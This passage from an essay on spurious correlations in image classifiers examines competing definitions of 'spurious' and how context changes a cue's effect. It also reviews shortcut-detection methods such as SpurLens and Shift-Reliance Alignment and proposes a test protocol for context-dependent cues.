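The least common objection is that the correlation is not causal, which is the standard definition of "spurious" in statistics. Some recent papers use this definition. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a boat and its blue background, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated if it is "predictive of the concept but not causally necessary for it". On a popular view, a correlation is causal if changing one thing also changes the other. Bell and Wang point out that this is hard to apply to a fixed set of training photographs, because nobody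 can change anything in them.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If we want a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, the background is spurious, even though waterbirds do spend more time near water. If we wanted the model to classify birds by habitat instead, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious.

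Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call correlations between a cue and a class spurious because they tend to change when real-world data changes. Their formal definition also requires the cue to occur with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that the strength of a correlation shouldn't determine whether it is spurious. Even if every hummingbird photograph had a feeder and no other photograph did, the feeder would still not be part of the bird.

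Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a more exact version of instability. Their paper is about choosing optimisation algorithms, but the definition also works for pictures. It divides the input into a core part (here, the bird) and a spurious part (the feeder), which must satisfy two conditions:

in training: P(class | bird, feeder) ≠ P(class | bird)
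in use: P(class | bird, feeder) = P(class | bird)

In training, the feeder adds information that the visible bird doesn't provide, perhaps because the bird is tiny or half hidden, but it adds none when the model is in use. A cue whose link with the class has only weakened is therefore not spurious under a literal reading of this definition, because it still helps a little in use.

Any definition based on instability also has to specify where people will use the model, which Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely do. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so if a feature had to be reliable in all of them, even a hummingbird's beak would be spurious.

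A correlation can be stable and still do harm. Online abuse often targets minority groups, and a system that learns this may flag neutral uses of words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Neuhaus and colleagues use "harmful" differently, for any spurious feature that can trigger the class on its own, even if the resulting error, such as labelling a flower "hummingbird", is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### The flower under each definition

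Suppose that a red flower triggers "hummingbird" in a garden and not in a market, with no bird in either picture.

| Spurious means | Garden | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Not causal | Spurious | Spurious |
| Irrelevant to the task | Spurious | Spurious |
| Unstable between training and use | Depends on how often hummingbirds visit the flowers | Spurious, if flowers there come without hummingbirds |
| Harmful in practice | Spurious, if the wrong label matters | Not spurious |

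Only the last row could support the view that the flower is spurious in the garden but not in the market. Instability can even give the opposite result, because red flowers might be good evidence for the class in a garden full of hummingbirds but would be no evidence for it in a market. Whether they are good evidence in the garden also depends on how the pictures are taken. People photographing hummingbirds wait for a bird to arrive, whereas a fixed camera would mostly record flowers alone.

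The table oversimplifies the causal question, because the answer depends on whether we change the photograph or the scene. Painting a flower into a photograph doesn't add a hummingbird, so by that test the correlation is spurious everywhere. But planting red flowers in a real garden may well attract hummingbirds. The flowers would then be a cause of the birds' presence, though not a necessary one, since hummingbirds also turn up elsewhere. Papers that define "spurious" as "non-causal" should specify which kind of change they mean.

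### From "no effect here" to "not spurious here"

The argument behind the phrase "not spurious anymore" seems to go like this:

1. The classifier doesn't answer "hummingbird" for the market picture.
2. So the flower has no effect on the classifier there.
3. A cue is spurious in a picture only if it affects the classifier there.
4. So the flower is not spurious in the market.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because competition from "grocery store" can change the label while the flower's effect stays the same. Even if the flower had no effect, that might be because the flower itself changed.

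Step 3 is a choice of definition. The causal and task-relevance definitions don't mention the classifier's response, and instability is a property of the data. So step 3 needs a separate argument, and there is a reasonable one.

### Spurious in a picture

If spuriousness depends on both the model and the picture, we can test it directly by comparing the model's logits for the picture with and without the flower. This also shows what caused a particular error, which is usually what someone with a wrong label wants to know. SpuFix also works picture by picture.

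The best argument for this reading, I think, is that we may have described the cue wrongly. 

Perhaps the network responds to red flowers only in front of soft green backgrounds. In that case, it learned the combination of flower and background, which the market picture doesn't contain. Calling the flower a spurious feature whose effect the market suppresses would imply that the network learned a broader rule than it did.

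### Spurious as a standing tendency

On the other reading, spuriousness is like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an object doesn't seem to need to behave in any particular way to have one. Similarly, a classifier could tend to mistake red flowers for hummingbirds even while it is labelling a market correctly, since its weights are the same in both scenes.

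This reading is more useful for predicting errors. If the flower is outweighed only because the stalls support "grocery store", it may determine the prediction in the same market after closing time, when the stalls are empty. Testing the classifier only on busy markets could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the flower is harmless.

On a simple account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser explains that philosophers widely reject such accounts, mainly because of two kinds of counterexample. A disposition is masked if something prevents it from showing, as when packing foam protects a glass that is still fragile. It is finkish if it disappears just when it would have shown, as when a device cuts the current in a live wire at the first touch. An ordinary classifier's weights don't change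 while it processes a picture, so masking is the relevant case here.

Competition fits the idea of masking well, because the flower still adds 4 to the hummingbird logit and a higher rival logit keeps the label from changing. Interaction fits less well. In the earlier example, where a market lowers a unit's input by 3.5, the flower's effect is blocked by the network's own weights, which training produced just as it produced the response to the flower, whereas the packing foam that protects a glass isn't part of the glass. It would be more accurate to say that this network tends to classify flowers in gardens as hummingbirds.

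The tendency reading also needs a limit. When two logits are almost tied, nearly any small change can decide the label, so almost every cue would count as spurious if one such picture were enough. One remedy is to average over a stated collection of pictures. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, do this by comparing two features in pairs of pictures. For the flower and the bird, their measure is

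S(flower) = share of pairs with the same answer − share of pairs with the same true label

over pairs that differ in the flower but agree on whether there is a bird. S(bird) is the same difference over pairs that differ in the bird but agree on the flower. The shortcut bias is [S(bird) − S(flower)] / 2, and the flower is a shortcut relative to the bird if this is positive.

Suppose a classifier relies only on the flower in garden pictures and only on the bird in market pictures. On garden pictures, S(flower) is 0 − 1 = −1 and S(bird) is 1 − 0 = 1, so the bias is 1. On market pictures, both values and the bias are 0. In a collection with equal numbers of garden and market pictures, and equal numbers of each combination of flower and bird, the bias is 0.5. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so the bias means little unless we know which collection it was measured on.

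It therefore seems best to call the flower a spurious feature of the classifier for a stated range of pictures, and to say separately whether it affects the answer in a given picture. In the backpack picture, the cue didn't trigger the class, but the classifier may still have the tendency to respond to it.

### Damaged buildings in damaged streets

Nobody wants the classifier to rely on the flower, but it is harder to decide whether a model should rely on surroundings in satellite images of disasters. Such models compare images from before and after a disaster and grade the damage to each building. Earthquakes and storms usually damage whole streets, so the state of neighbouring buildings is evidence about the building being graded. It is also a shortcut that fails when a gas explosion destroys a single house.

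*Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on xBD, a collection of satellite images covering 19 disasters. About 80% of the test buildings had the same damage level as at least three quarters of their neighbours within roughly 30 metres. The models graded 94% to 96% of these buildings correctly, but they missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

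Isolated damage might just be harder to see, so the researchers moved buildings into new neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' pixels. They sampled 500 damaged and 500 intact buildings and pasted each onto an empty site. The table gives the results for disasters other than floods. Its last column is for a model that sees only the building and a four-pixel rim around it.

| Test | Seven existing models | Building-only model |
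|---|---|---|
| Damaged building among intact ones, still called damaged | 11–23% | 90–91% |
| Intact building among damaged ones, called damaged | 73–87% | 4–5% |

The building's own pixels were usually enough for the right answer, but the existing models mostly relied on its surroundings. Pasted edges can't easily explain this, because the errors go in opposite directions depending on the neighbourhood. When the researchers removed the building and left only damaged surroundings, the models still predicted damage at 56% to 89% of the empty sites.

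However, the building-only model, which ignores the neighbours, performed worse overall. Guo and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 0.744 for it and 0.785 for a model that saw the surroundings. Macro-F1 averages a score for each damage level and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The building-only model also missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, so the shortcut isn't the only reason models miss them. Such buildings are rare in training and may look different from those in a field of debris.

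The condition of neighbouring buildings is a mostly spurious cue by the causal definition, because the same earthquake damages both them and the building being assessed. By the instability definition, whether it is spurious depends on the disaster. In xBD's non-flood events, 10% of damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. A model that relies on neighbours would be much less reliable in İslahiye.

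A building's surroundings become relevant to its damage label when the disaster is a flood. The official damage scale counts water around a building as minor damage, and a building surrounded by water or mud as major damage, so the surroundings are part of what the label means. Removing them lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 for floods and by only 0.01 for other disasters. The flower's case is roughly the reverse, since its effect seems to vary between scenes while its relevance to the task stays the same.

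Guo and colleagues' remedy keeps the neighbours as evidence but gives them less influence. They combine an existing model with the building-only model and a third model trained on buildings with swapped surroundings, then choose the damage level with the highest total log-probability. This reduced the share of relocated intact buildings that the models called damaged from 73–87% to 27–44%, and macro-F1 rose slightly for all nine models. They use the existing model alone for floods, where the remedy made five of the nine models worse.

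## What context dependence means for detecting shortcuts

If a cue is spurious only for a stated range of pictures, the results of a search for shortcuts depend on the pictures searched. In a hypothetical example, we run a classifier on 1,000 photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds.

| Setting | Photographs | Trigger rate | Labelled "hummingbird" | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
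| Garden | 600 | 60% | 360 | 85% |
| Patio | 300 | 20% | 60 | 14% |
| Indoors | 100 | 2% | 2 | 0.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 42.2% | 422 | 100% |

Using the whole collection, we would report a trigger rate of 42.2% and call the feeder a serious problem. Someone who tested only indoor photographs would find a rate of 2% and probably stop investigating. If we kept the 422 errors as a test set, the rate would be close to 100%. If the classifier's users take 100 garden, 200 patio and 700 indoor pictures, we should expect 60 + 40 + 14 = 114 errors, or 11.4%.

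All four figures are correct for their own collections. The trouble starts when someone quotes one of them as the strength of the feeder.

### Searching for images that already fool a model

Spurious ImageNet and DASH both select photographs partly because some model gets them wrong. In the example, this selection would raise the share of garden pictures from 60% to 85% and leave only two indoor pictures, too few to draw any conclusion about feeders indoors.

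The selected pictures also overstate the effect in gardens. If we took new photographs of feeders in the same mix of settings as the 422 errors, the classifier would mislabel about 54% of them (0.85 × 60% + 0.14 × 20%, plus almost nothing from indoors). The rate is 100% among the selected pictures because selecting errors also picks out individual pictures that happened to have other features that favor the error, such as a large feeder or no strong rival class.

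Images that a model appears to get wrong are more likely to be mislabeled. A photograph labeled "feeder, no hummingbird" may have a hummingbird in the corner, and a model that detects it will be marked wrong. Mohammad and Younis audited 837 questions on which at least 27 of 30 vision-language models had been marked wrong. Another model, not among the 30 tested, judged the label wrong for 722 of them, compared with 6 of 218 randomly chosen questions that it could decide. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) examines a sample of 100 apparent failures of a vision-language model, of which 45 were real errors, 37 had wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. A committee of three language models rejected 36 of the 37 mislabeled cases, but also a third of the real errors.

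Stricter selection leaves a larger share of wrong labels. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), that share rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time a screen halves the number of surviving images. In the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of hard images, 32% of images had no correct label among the accepted answers. But ImageNet-A, another such benchmark, had about the same rate as ImageNet itself, so selecting hard images doesn't always produce more wrong labels.

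A test set built from one model's errors is also a poor basis for comparing models. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tests whether models can match captions to images. Models were 14 to 42 points less accurate when the wrong candidates were mined with the model being tested than when they were handmade. Candidates mined with other models were easier than the handmade ones. Likewise, a feeder collection gathered from one classifier's mistakes would probably make that classifier look worse than its competitors.

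Searching for errors is still a good way to discover that feeders can trigger the label "hummingbird". To estimate how often they do, we need to choose new photographs of feeders before running the classifier on them, and count the ones it gets right as well as the ones it gets wrong.

### Removing the cue

Removal tests usually start from pictures that contain the class, because those are the pictures a dataset has. For feeders, these are mostly pictures of gardens with a hummingbird, and the bird can hide the feeder's effect.

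In the earlier worked example, the hummingbird logit starts at 1, the feeder adds 4 and the best rival has a logit of 3. Suppose a visible bird adds 6. With both the bird and the feeder, "hummingbird" leads by 8. Removing the feeder cuts the lead to 4, but the two-class probability falls only from nearly 1 to 0.98. Without the bird, removing the same feeder lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. Someone who measured probabilities only on hummingbird pictures would conclude that the feeder hardly matters.

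In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) take photographs that a model classifies correctly, remove one of the 196 image patches at a time, and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. Deleting a patch from the model's input avoids a problem with covering it in grey, which is that the model can react to the grey. But if a background object, such as a feeder, spans ten patches, nine-tenths of it is still visible after each removal, so the method could miss it even if the model's answer depends on the object as a whole.

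The stage at which we remove the cue also matters. Wang and Lu replaced a network's internal values at the cue's location with the values from a matching picture without the cue, one layer at a time. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the logit. Beyond a median depth of between 57% and 66%, depending on the network and dataset, it no longer undid most of the effect, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. A test that removes the cue at its location in late layers could therefore miss a cue that still determines the answer.

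Removing the cue from the picture itself avoids this, but it can also remove useful evidence. On Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, removing the cue lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.0% on pictures where the background matches the bird. A drop in accuracy after removal shows that the model used the cue, but not whether the cue would cause errors elsewhere.

### Adding the cue to neutral images

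Pasting a feeder into pictures without hummingbirds directly tests whether the feeder triggers the hummingbird class, although pasting can itself affect the result. The result also depends on which pictures we choose. If we choose rooms because they have nothing to do with birds, the trigger rate in the example is 2%, so a test on 20 pictures has a 67% chance of producing no errors. A plain grey background can instead exaggerate the feeder's effect because it gives little support to other classes. A weak cue can trigger the class there but not in any real scene.

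If a classifier has learned a combination of cues, such as a feeder in front of soft green foliage, adding only the feeder or only the foliage to an image of a room would not reveal it.

An image generator can vary properties that we can't cut out and paste. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes Detect, a tool that uses the generator StyleGAN. StyleGAN has internal controls, called channels, that each tend to change one visible property. Detect generates a picture, finds the channels to which the classifier is most sensitive, and changes each one separately in the direction that should lower the logit. A vision-language model then classifies each change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For example, removing the glasses is relevant if the task is to recognise glasses, but raising an eyebrow isn't.

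Under one definition, an irrelevant feature is spurious if at least one pair of pictures, differing only in that feature, has logits that differ by more than a threshold. In the search for spurious features, the threshold was 40% of the original logit. This definition is good at catching context-dependent shortcuts, because a feeder that changes the logits enough in just one garden still counts as spurious. But it doesn't distinguish a feature that matters in one picture from a feature that matters in all of them.

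The results suggest that this difference is large. On the glasses task, Detect found 236 influential channels for a ResNet-50, but only 94 of them were influential in more than one generated face. For a vision transformer called SWAG, it found 450, and only 60 were influential in more than one. Some of the others may well work on many faces, because Detect tries only the most sensitive channels for each picture and so never tested most channels on most faces. To tell whether a channel works on only one face or was only tried on one, we would have to apply every channel on the list to the same set of faces.

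The controls are also imperfect. Changing the glasses can slightly change the shading or the eyebrows, and Chen and colleagues ignore such side effects when the main change is relevant. If a cue's effect depends on its surroundings, a small side effect may have caused the observed difference.

### Asking a language model for likely cues

SpurLens, by Hosseini and colleagues, automates the search for cues by asking GPT-4 for 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of the class but aren't part of it. GPT-4 then answers a series of filter questions about each suggestion. A cue must be able to exist without the class and must not be part of the class object. It is also rejected if it nearly always comes with the class, or the class with it. Other questions remove cues that have no clear outline in a picture, such as sunlight, and cues that most people would confuse with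 the class object.

An object detector next scores every picture for each remaining cue. The score is the detector's highest confidence that the cue is present, or 0 if it finds nothing. For each cue, SpurLens takes the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and asks the vision-language model three versions of a yes-or-no question about the class. On pictures without the class object, the result is

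gap = share of "yes" answers with the cue − share of "yes" answers without it

SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap. For the model LLaVA and the class "bird", it was "feeder".

People agreed with the detector about whether a cue was present in about 90% of the pictures they checked. When they relabelled the pictures for 20 object-cue pairs, the new gaps, measured on pictures that contained the object, correlated with the original ones at 0.988. SpurLens therefore reliably measures the average difference between photographs with the cue and photographs without it. But those groups differ in much more than the cue, since pictures with a feeder also tend to have gardens. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this measures a correlation, not the cue's causal contribution.

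An average can also hide a context-bound shortcut. Suppose a tenth of the pictures share a context, and one cue triggers the class in 60% of those and none of the rest. Another cue triggers it in 8% of pictures in every context. The first cue averages only 6%, so SpurLens would report the second. The pictures with the highest detector scores presumably show the cue large and typical, so the gap may come mostly from a single kind of scene. The gap shrinks as the researchers include more pictures and levels off at about 60 per group.

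SpurLens leaves some cues untested. One filter prompt gives "train" and "railroad" as an example of an inseparable pair to reject, but railway tracks affected a freight car classifier when researchers edited them into pictures. A language model is also unlikely to suggest beads as a spurious cue for leopards. The filters require an object with clear edges, so SpurLens can't propose a colour, a blurred background or a combination of a feeder and a garden. Hosseini and colleagues accept these omissions because they aim to find some strong cues reliably, not to find every cue.

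Ravuru and Srivastava add the missing causal step, though for text classifiers. Their system finds word patterns that correlate with a label, then has a language model rewrite each text without the pattern while keeping its meaning. Of ten patterns that correlated with labels in a collection of sentence pairs, the model BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The same two steps would suit images. But the test measures the average change in probability, so it could miss a pattern that matters a lot in a few texts.

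### Predicting errors with Shift-Reliance Alignment

Mohammad and Younis try to predict how often a cue will mislead a vision-language model in a new set of images, without running the model on them. They want to help people choose between such models. A building inspector, for example, needs one that detects when safety equipment is missing from a scene where it would be expected.

They first measure how much a model relies on the scene. They take 100 labelled photographs from COCO, choose an object in each, and erase every instance of it with an inpainting program, leaving the objects that usually accompany it. If they erase a keyboard from a desk, for example, the monitor and mouse still suggest one. They ask the model whether the edited picture contains the erased object, and then whether it contains an unrelated absent object, such as a zebra. The correct answer to both questions is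 "no".

reliance = P(wrong answer about the erased object) − P(wrong answer about the unrelated object)

The second question is the matched control. A model that answers "yes" to everything, or that makes errors on inpainted images in general, will do badly on both questions, and the subtraction removes this shared effect. For written cues, the misleading edit adds a sentence saying that a visible object is absent, and the control adds one that matches the picture.

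The second quantity is the shift, the proportion of questions in the new collection on which the cue suggests the wrong answer. For scenes, this means questions about an absent object when at least two of its five most closely associated companions are present. A separate detector estimates the proportion, and the researchers correct it for the detector's known error rates. The prediction is then

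predicted error = source error + reliance × shift

where the source error is the model's error on ordinary labelled questions. With several cues, the formula adds one product for each.

Suppose model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 0.5, and model B has 10% and 0.2. If the cue misleads on a tenth of the questions in one collection, the formula gives an error of 10% for A and 12% for B. If it misleads on 80% in another, the formula gives 45% for A and 26% for B. The ranking reverses, so no single leaderboard could rank the models correctly for both collections.

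### How well the predictions did

Reliance on a cue predicts which models the cue will mislead. The clearest evidence comes from photographs of objects with a handwritten sticker that names something else. Among nine models not used to design the method, reliance on pasted words had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the increase in wrong answers that the real stickers caused. Among 18 models, reliance on the scene had a correlation of 0.78 with false reports of objects in unedited COCO photographs.

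Reliance was a weaker predictor on DASH-B, which uses pictures that other models had already got wrong. A model's general tendency to answer "yes" was the better predictor there, and once the researchers controlled for it, reliance had no predictive value for the nine new models. This may be another effect of selecting pictures that had caused errors.

The method also helped to choose models. The researchers tested this on new pictures from the OpenImages and Objects365 collections, with predictions fixed in advance. Picking the model with the lowest source error led to an error of 30.4%, compared with 18.8% when picking the one with the lowest predicted error. On COCO, the two choices were practically tied, at 6.6% and 6.4%, although the researchers had predicted an improvement there too.

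They also released CueDial, a benchmark of 32,621 questions in which the proportion of misleading questions can be set from zero to one half. When a pasted sentence denied that a visible object was present, the models it misled stayed confident. Choosing the most confident model therefore led to an error more than 40 points above the best model's, while choosing with Shift-Reliance Alignment kept the error within 3 points of the best model's.

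### Where the formula assumes that context doesn't matter

The formula uses a single reliance value for each cue. With one cue, the error rises linearly with the shift only if the model has one error rate on all misleading questions and another on all the rest. Mohammad and Younis state this assumption explicitly.

The prediction fails for the feeder. Reliance would be 0.422 if we measured it on the original 1,000 photographs and the classifier made no errors on the control. For a new collection that consists entirely of feeders without hummingbirds, the shift is 1, so the predicted error is 42.2%. With the deployment mix, which is mostly indoor pictures, the actual error is 11.4%. The shift is the same for both mixes because it measures how often the cue misleads, regardless of the surroundings.

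Something similar happened on COCO. The table shows the average predicted and actual percentage error of 21 models on test sets where 80% of the questions are misleading. The last column excludes questions that the label audit flagged.

| Collection | Predicted | Actual | Actual, after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| OpenImages | 32.1 | 28.7 | 19.2 |
| Objects365 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 20.4 |

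All 21 models correctly answered about 70% of COCO's misleading questions, compared with 31% for OpenImages and 35% to 41% for Objects365. The datasets had the same proportion of misleading questions, so these questions must have differed in how misleading they were.

Surprisingly, the prediction was worst on the same collection that supplied the 100 photographs for measuring reliance. I suspect this is partly because reliance was measured by erasing an object. Erasing a keyboard from a desk leaves a gap in front of the monitor where the keyboard belonged. A natural COCO picture with a monitor, a mouse and no keyboard may look quite different. So the edits probably test the scenes in which the cue is strongest.

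Traces of the erased object also contribute to the gap on COCO, but they don't explain all of it. An object detector still found the object in 20 of the 100 edited pictures, and excluding those pictures lowered the average reliance only from 0.274 to 0.228. The researchers also mention that the models may have seen COCO's pictures in training, but nobody has tested this.

CueDial can't show whether a cue depends on context, because it draws its questions at random from fixed pools. If 60% of the misleading pool shows gardens, about 60% of the misleading questions in every test set will too, and the expected error will rise in a straight line with the share of misleading questions whether or not the cue depends on context. CueDial would need a separate pool for each kind of scene.

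The style of a cue also changes its effect. Mohammad and Younis drew their misleading sentences in four ways, including a red banner and a bare label. For six models, a fifth design changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from one of the four designs. Averaging over all four improved the predictions, which is a good reason to vary the style of any cue before measuring its strength.

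A simple repair is to treat each combination of cue and setting as a cue of its own:

predicted error = source error + sum over settings of (reliance in the setting × share of questions that mislead there)

For the feeder, with a source error of 0, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.114, which is correct. But this method needs more pictures. With 100 edited pictures, the standard error of a typical model's reliance is 0.033. With a third as many in each setting, it would be about 0.057, and the models would be hard to tell apart because the standard deviation between them is only 0.073.

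### A test protocol

A test for context dependence has to vary the setting and compare each picture with a copy without the cue.

1. List the settings, the styles of feeder and the share of each setting in real use before running the classifier. Choose the scenes without looking at its answers, and make sure that none contains a hummingbird.
2. For each scene, make one copy with each style of feeder, at the same size and in a comparable place. Keep the original without a feeder, and add a placebo, such as a plain object of the same outline.
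3. Have people inspect the edits without knowing the classifier's answers. Discard an edit only because it looks wrong, never because the feeder had no effect, and report how many edits failed in each setting.
4. Record the logits of all classes for every copy. For each scene, calculate how much the feeder changes the hummingbird logit and how much it changes the lead over the best rival.
5. Report the trigger rate for each setting and style, next to the share of pictures without a feeder that the classifier also labels "hummingbird".
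6. Compare the results with unedited photographs of feeders in the same settings.

As in the proposed flower test, we can use the logits from step 4 to distinguish competition from an interaction, and the placebo to help rule out editing as the cause. If the effect appears in only one style, we have described the cue too broadly.

Testing every setting with every style also catches failures that occur only in a particular combination, such as the failure on the rendered orange in the mountains. For a vision-language model, the wording of the question is another factor to vary across these combinations.

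The report should include the spread as well as the averages. An average effect of 4 in gardens could mean 4 in every garden, or 8 in half of them and nothing in the others, and the second case suggests that "garden" is the wrong description of what matters. The deployment-weighted mean is

expected trigger rate = sum over settings of (share of the setting in use × trigger rate there)

which gives 11.4% in the example. The worst setting, gardens at 60%, belongs next to it, because an average of 11.4% is little comfort to someone who photographs only gardens. When there are many settings, the highest rate will be partly luck, so it is worth measuring that setting again with new scenes.

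The number of pictures in each setting should reflect how people will use the classifier. Two errors in 100 indoor photographs are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6% to 7% (95% interval). Indoor pictures make up 70% of the deployment mix, so this uncertainty alone means the expected overall error rate could be anywhere from 10.4% to 14.9%.

### What it costs

The number of pictures grows quickly. With five settings and 50 scenes in each, there are 250 scenes. Each scene needs six versions (the original, one with a placebo and one for each of four feeder styles), so a single cue takes 1,500 pictures. Adding three sizes and three positions, with a placebo for each combination of size and position, raises the total to 11,500. Even the smaller design would need 483,000 pictures to cover all 322 spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet.

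Checking the edited pictures takes longer than running the models. Mohammad and Younis needed about 1,200 runs to measure a model's reliance, which took a few minutes for most models on one graphics card. At 20 seconds per picture, a person needs more than eight hours to check 1,500 pictures. A sensible compromise is to test every combination of setting and style on a few scenes first, then add scenes where the effect seems to vary. This can still miss a shortcut that works in only a few scenes of one kind.

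Edit artefacts are harder to deal with because they may depend on the setting. A feeder cut out of a sunny garden photograph matches another garden better than it matches a kitchen, so the kitchen edits will look worse and more of them will fail inspection. The kitchens in the edits that pass may be unusually bright. A placebo shows how much the classifier reacts to editing in general, but not how it would react to a real feeder in a dim kitchen. Step 6 addresses this with unedited photographs, though ones of feeders in dim kitchens may be hard to find.

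The protocol also covers only the settings someone thought to list. If the feeder works mainly in front of shop windows and nobody included shop windows, the shortcut will go unnoticed even if every number in the report is accurate. The best protection is to test a random sample of pictures from real use without first sorting them into settings, though the sample may miss a rare setting.
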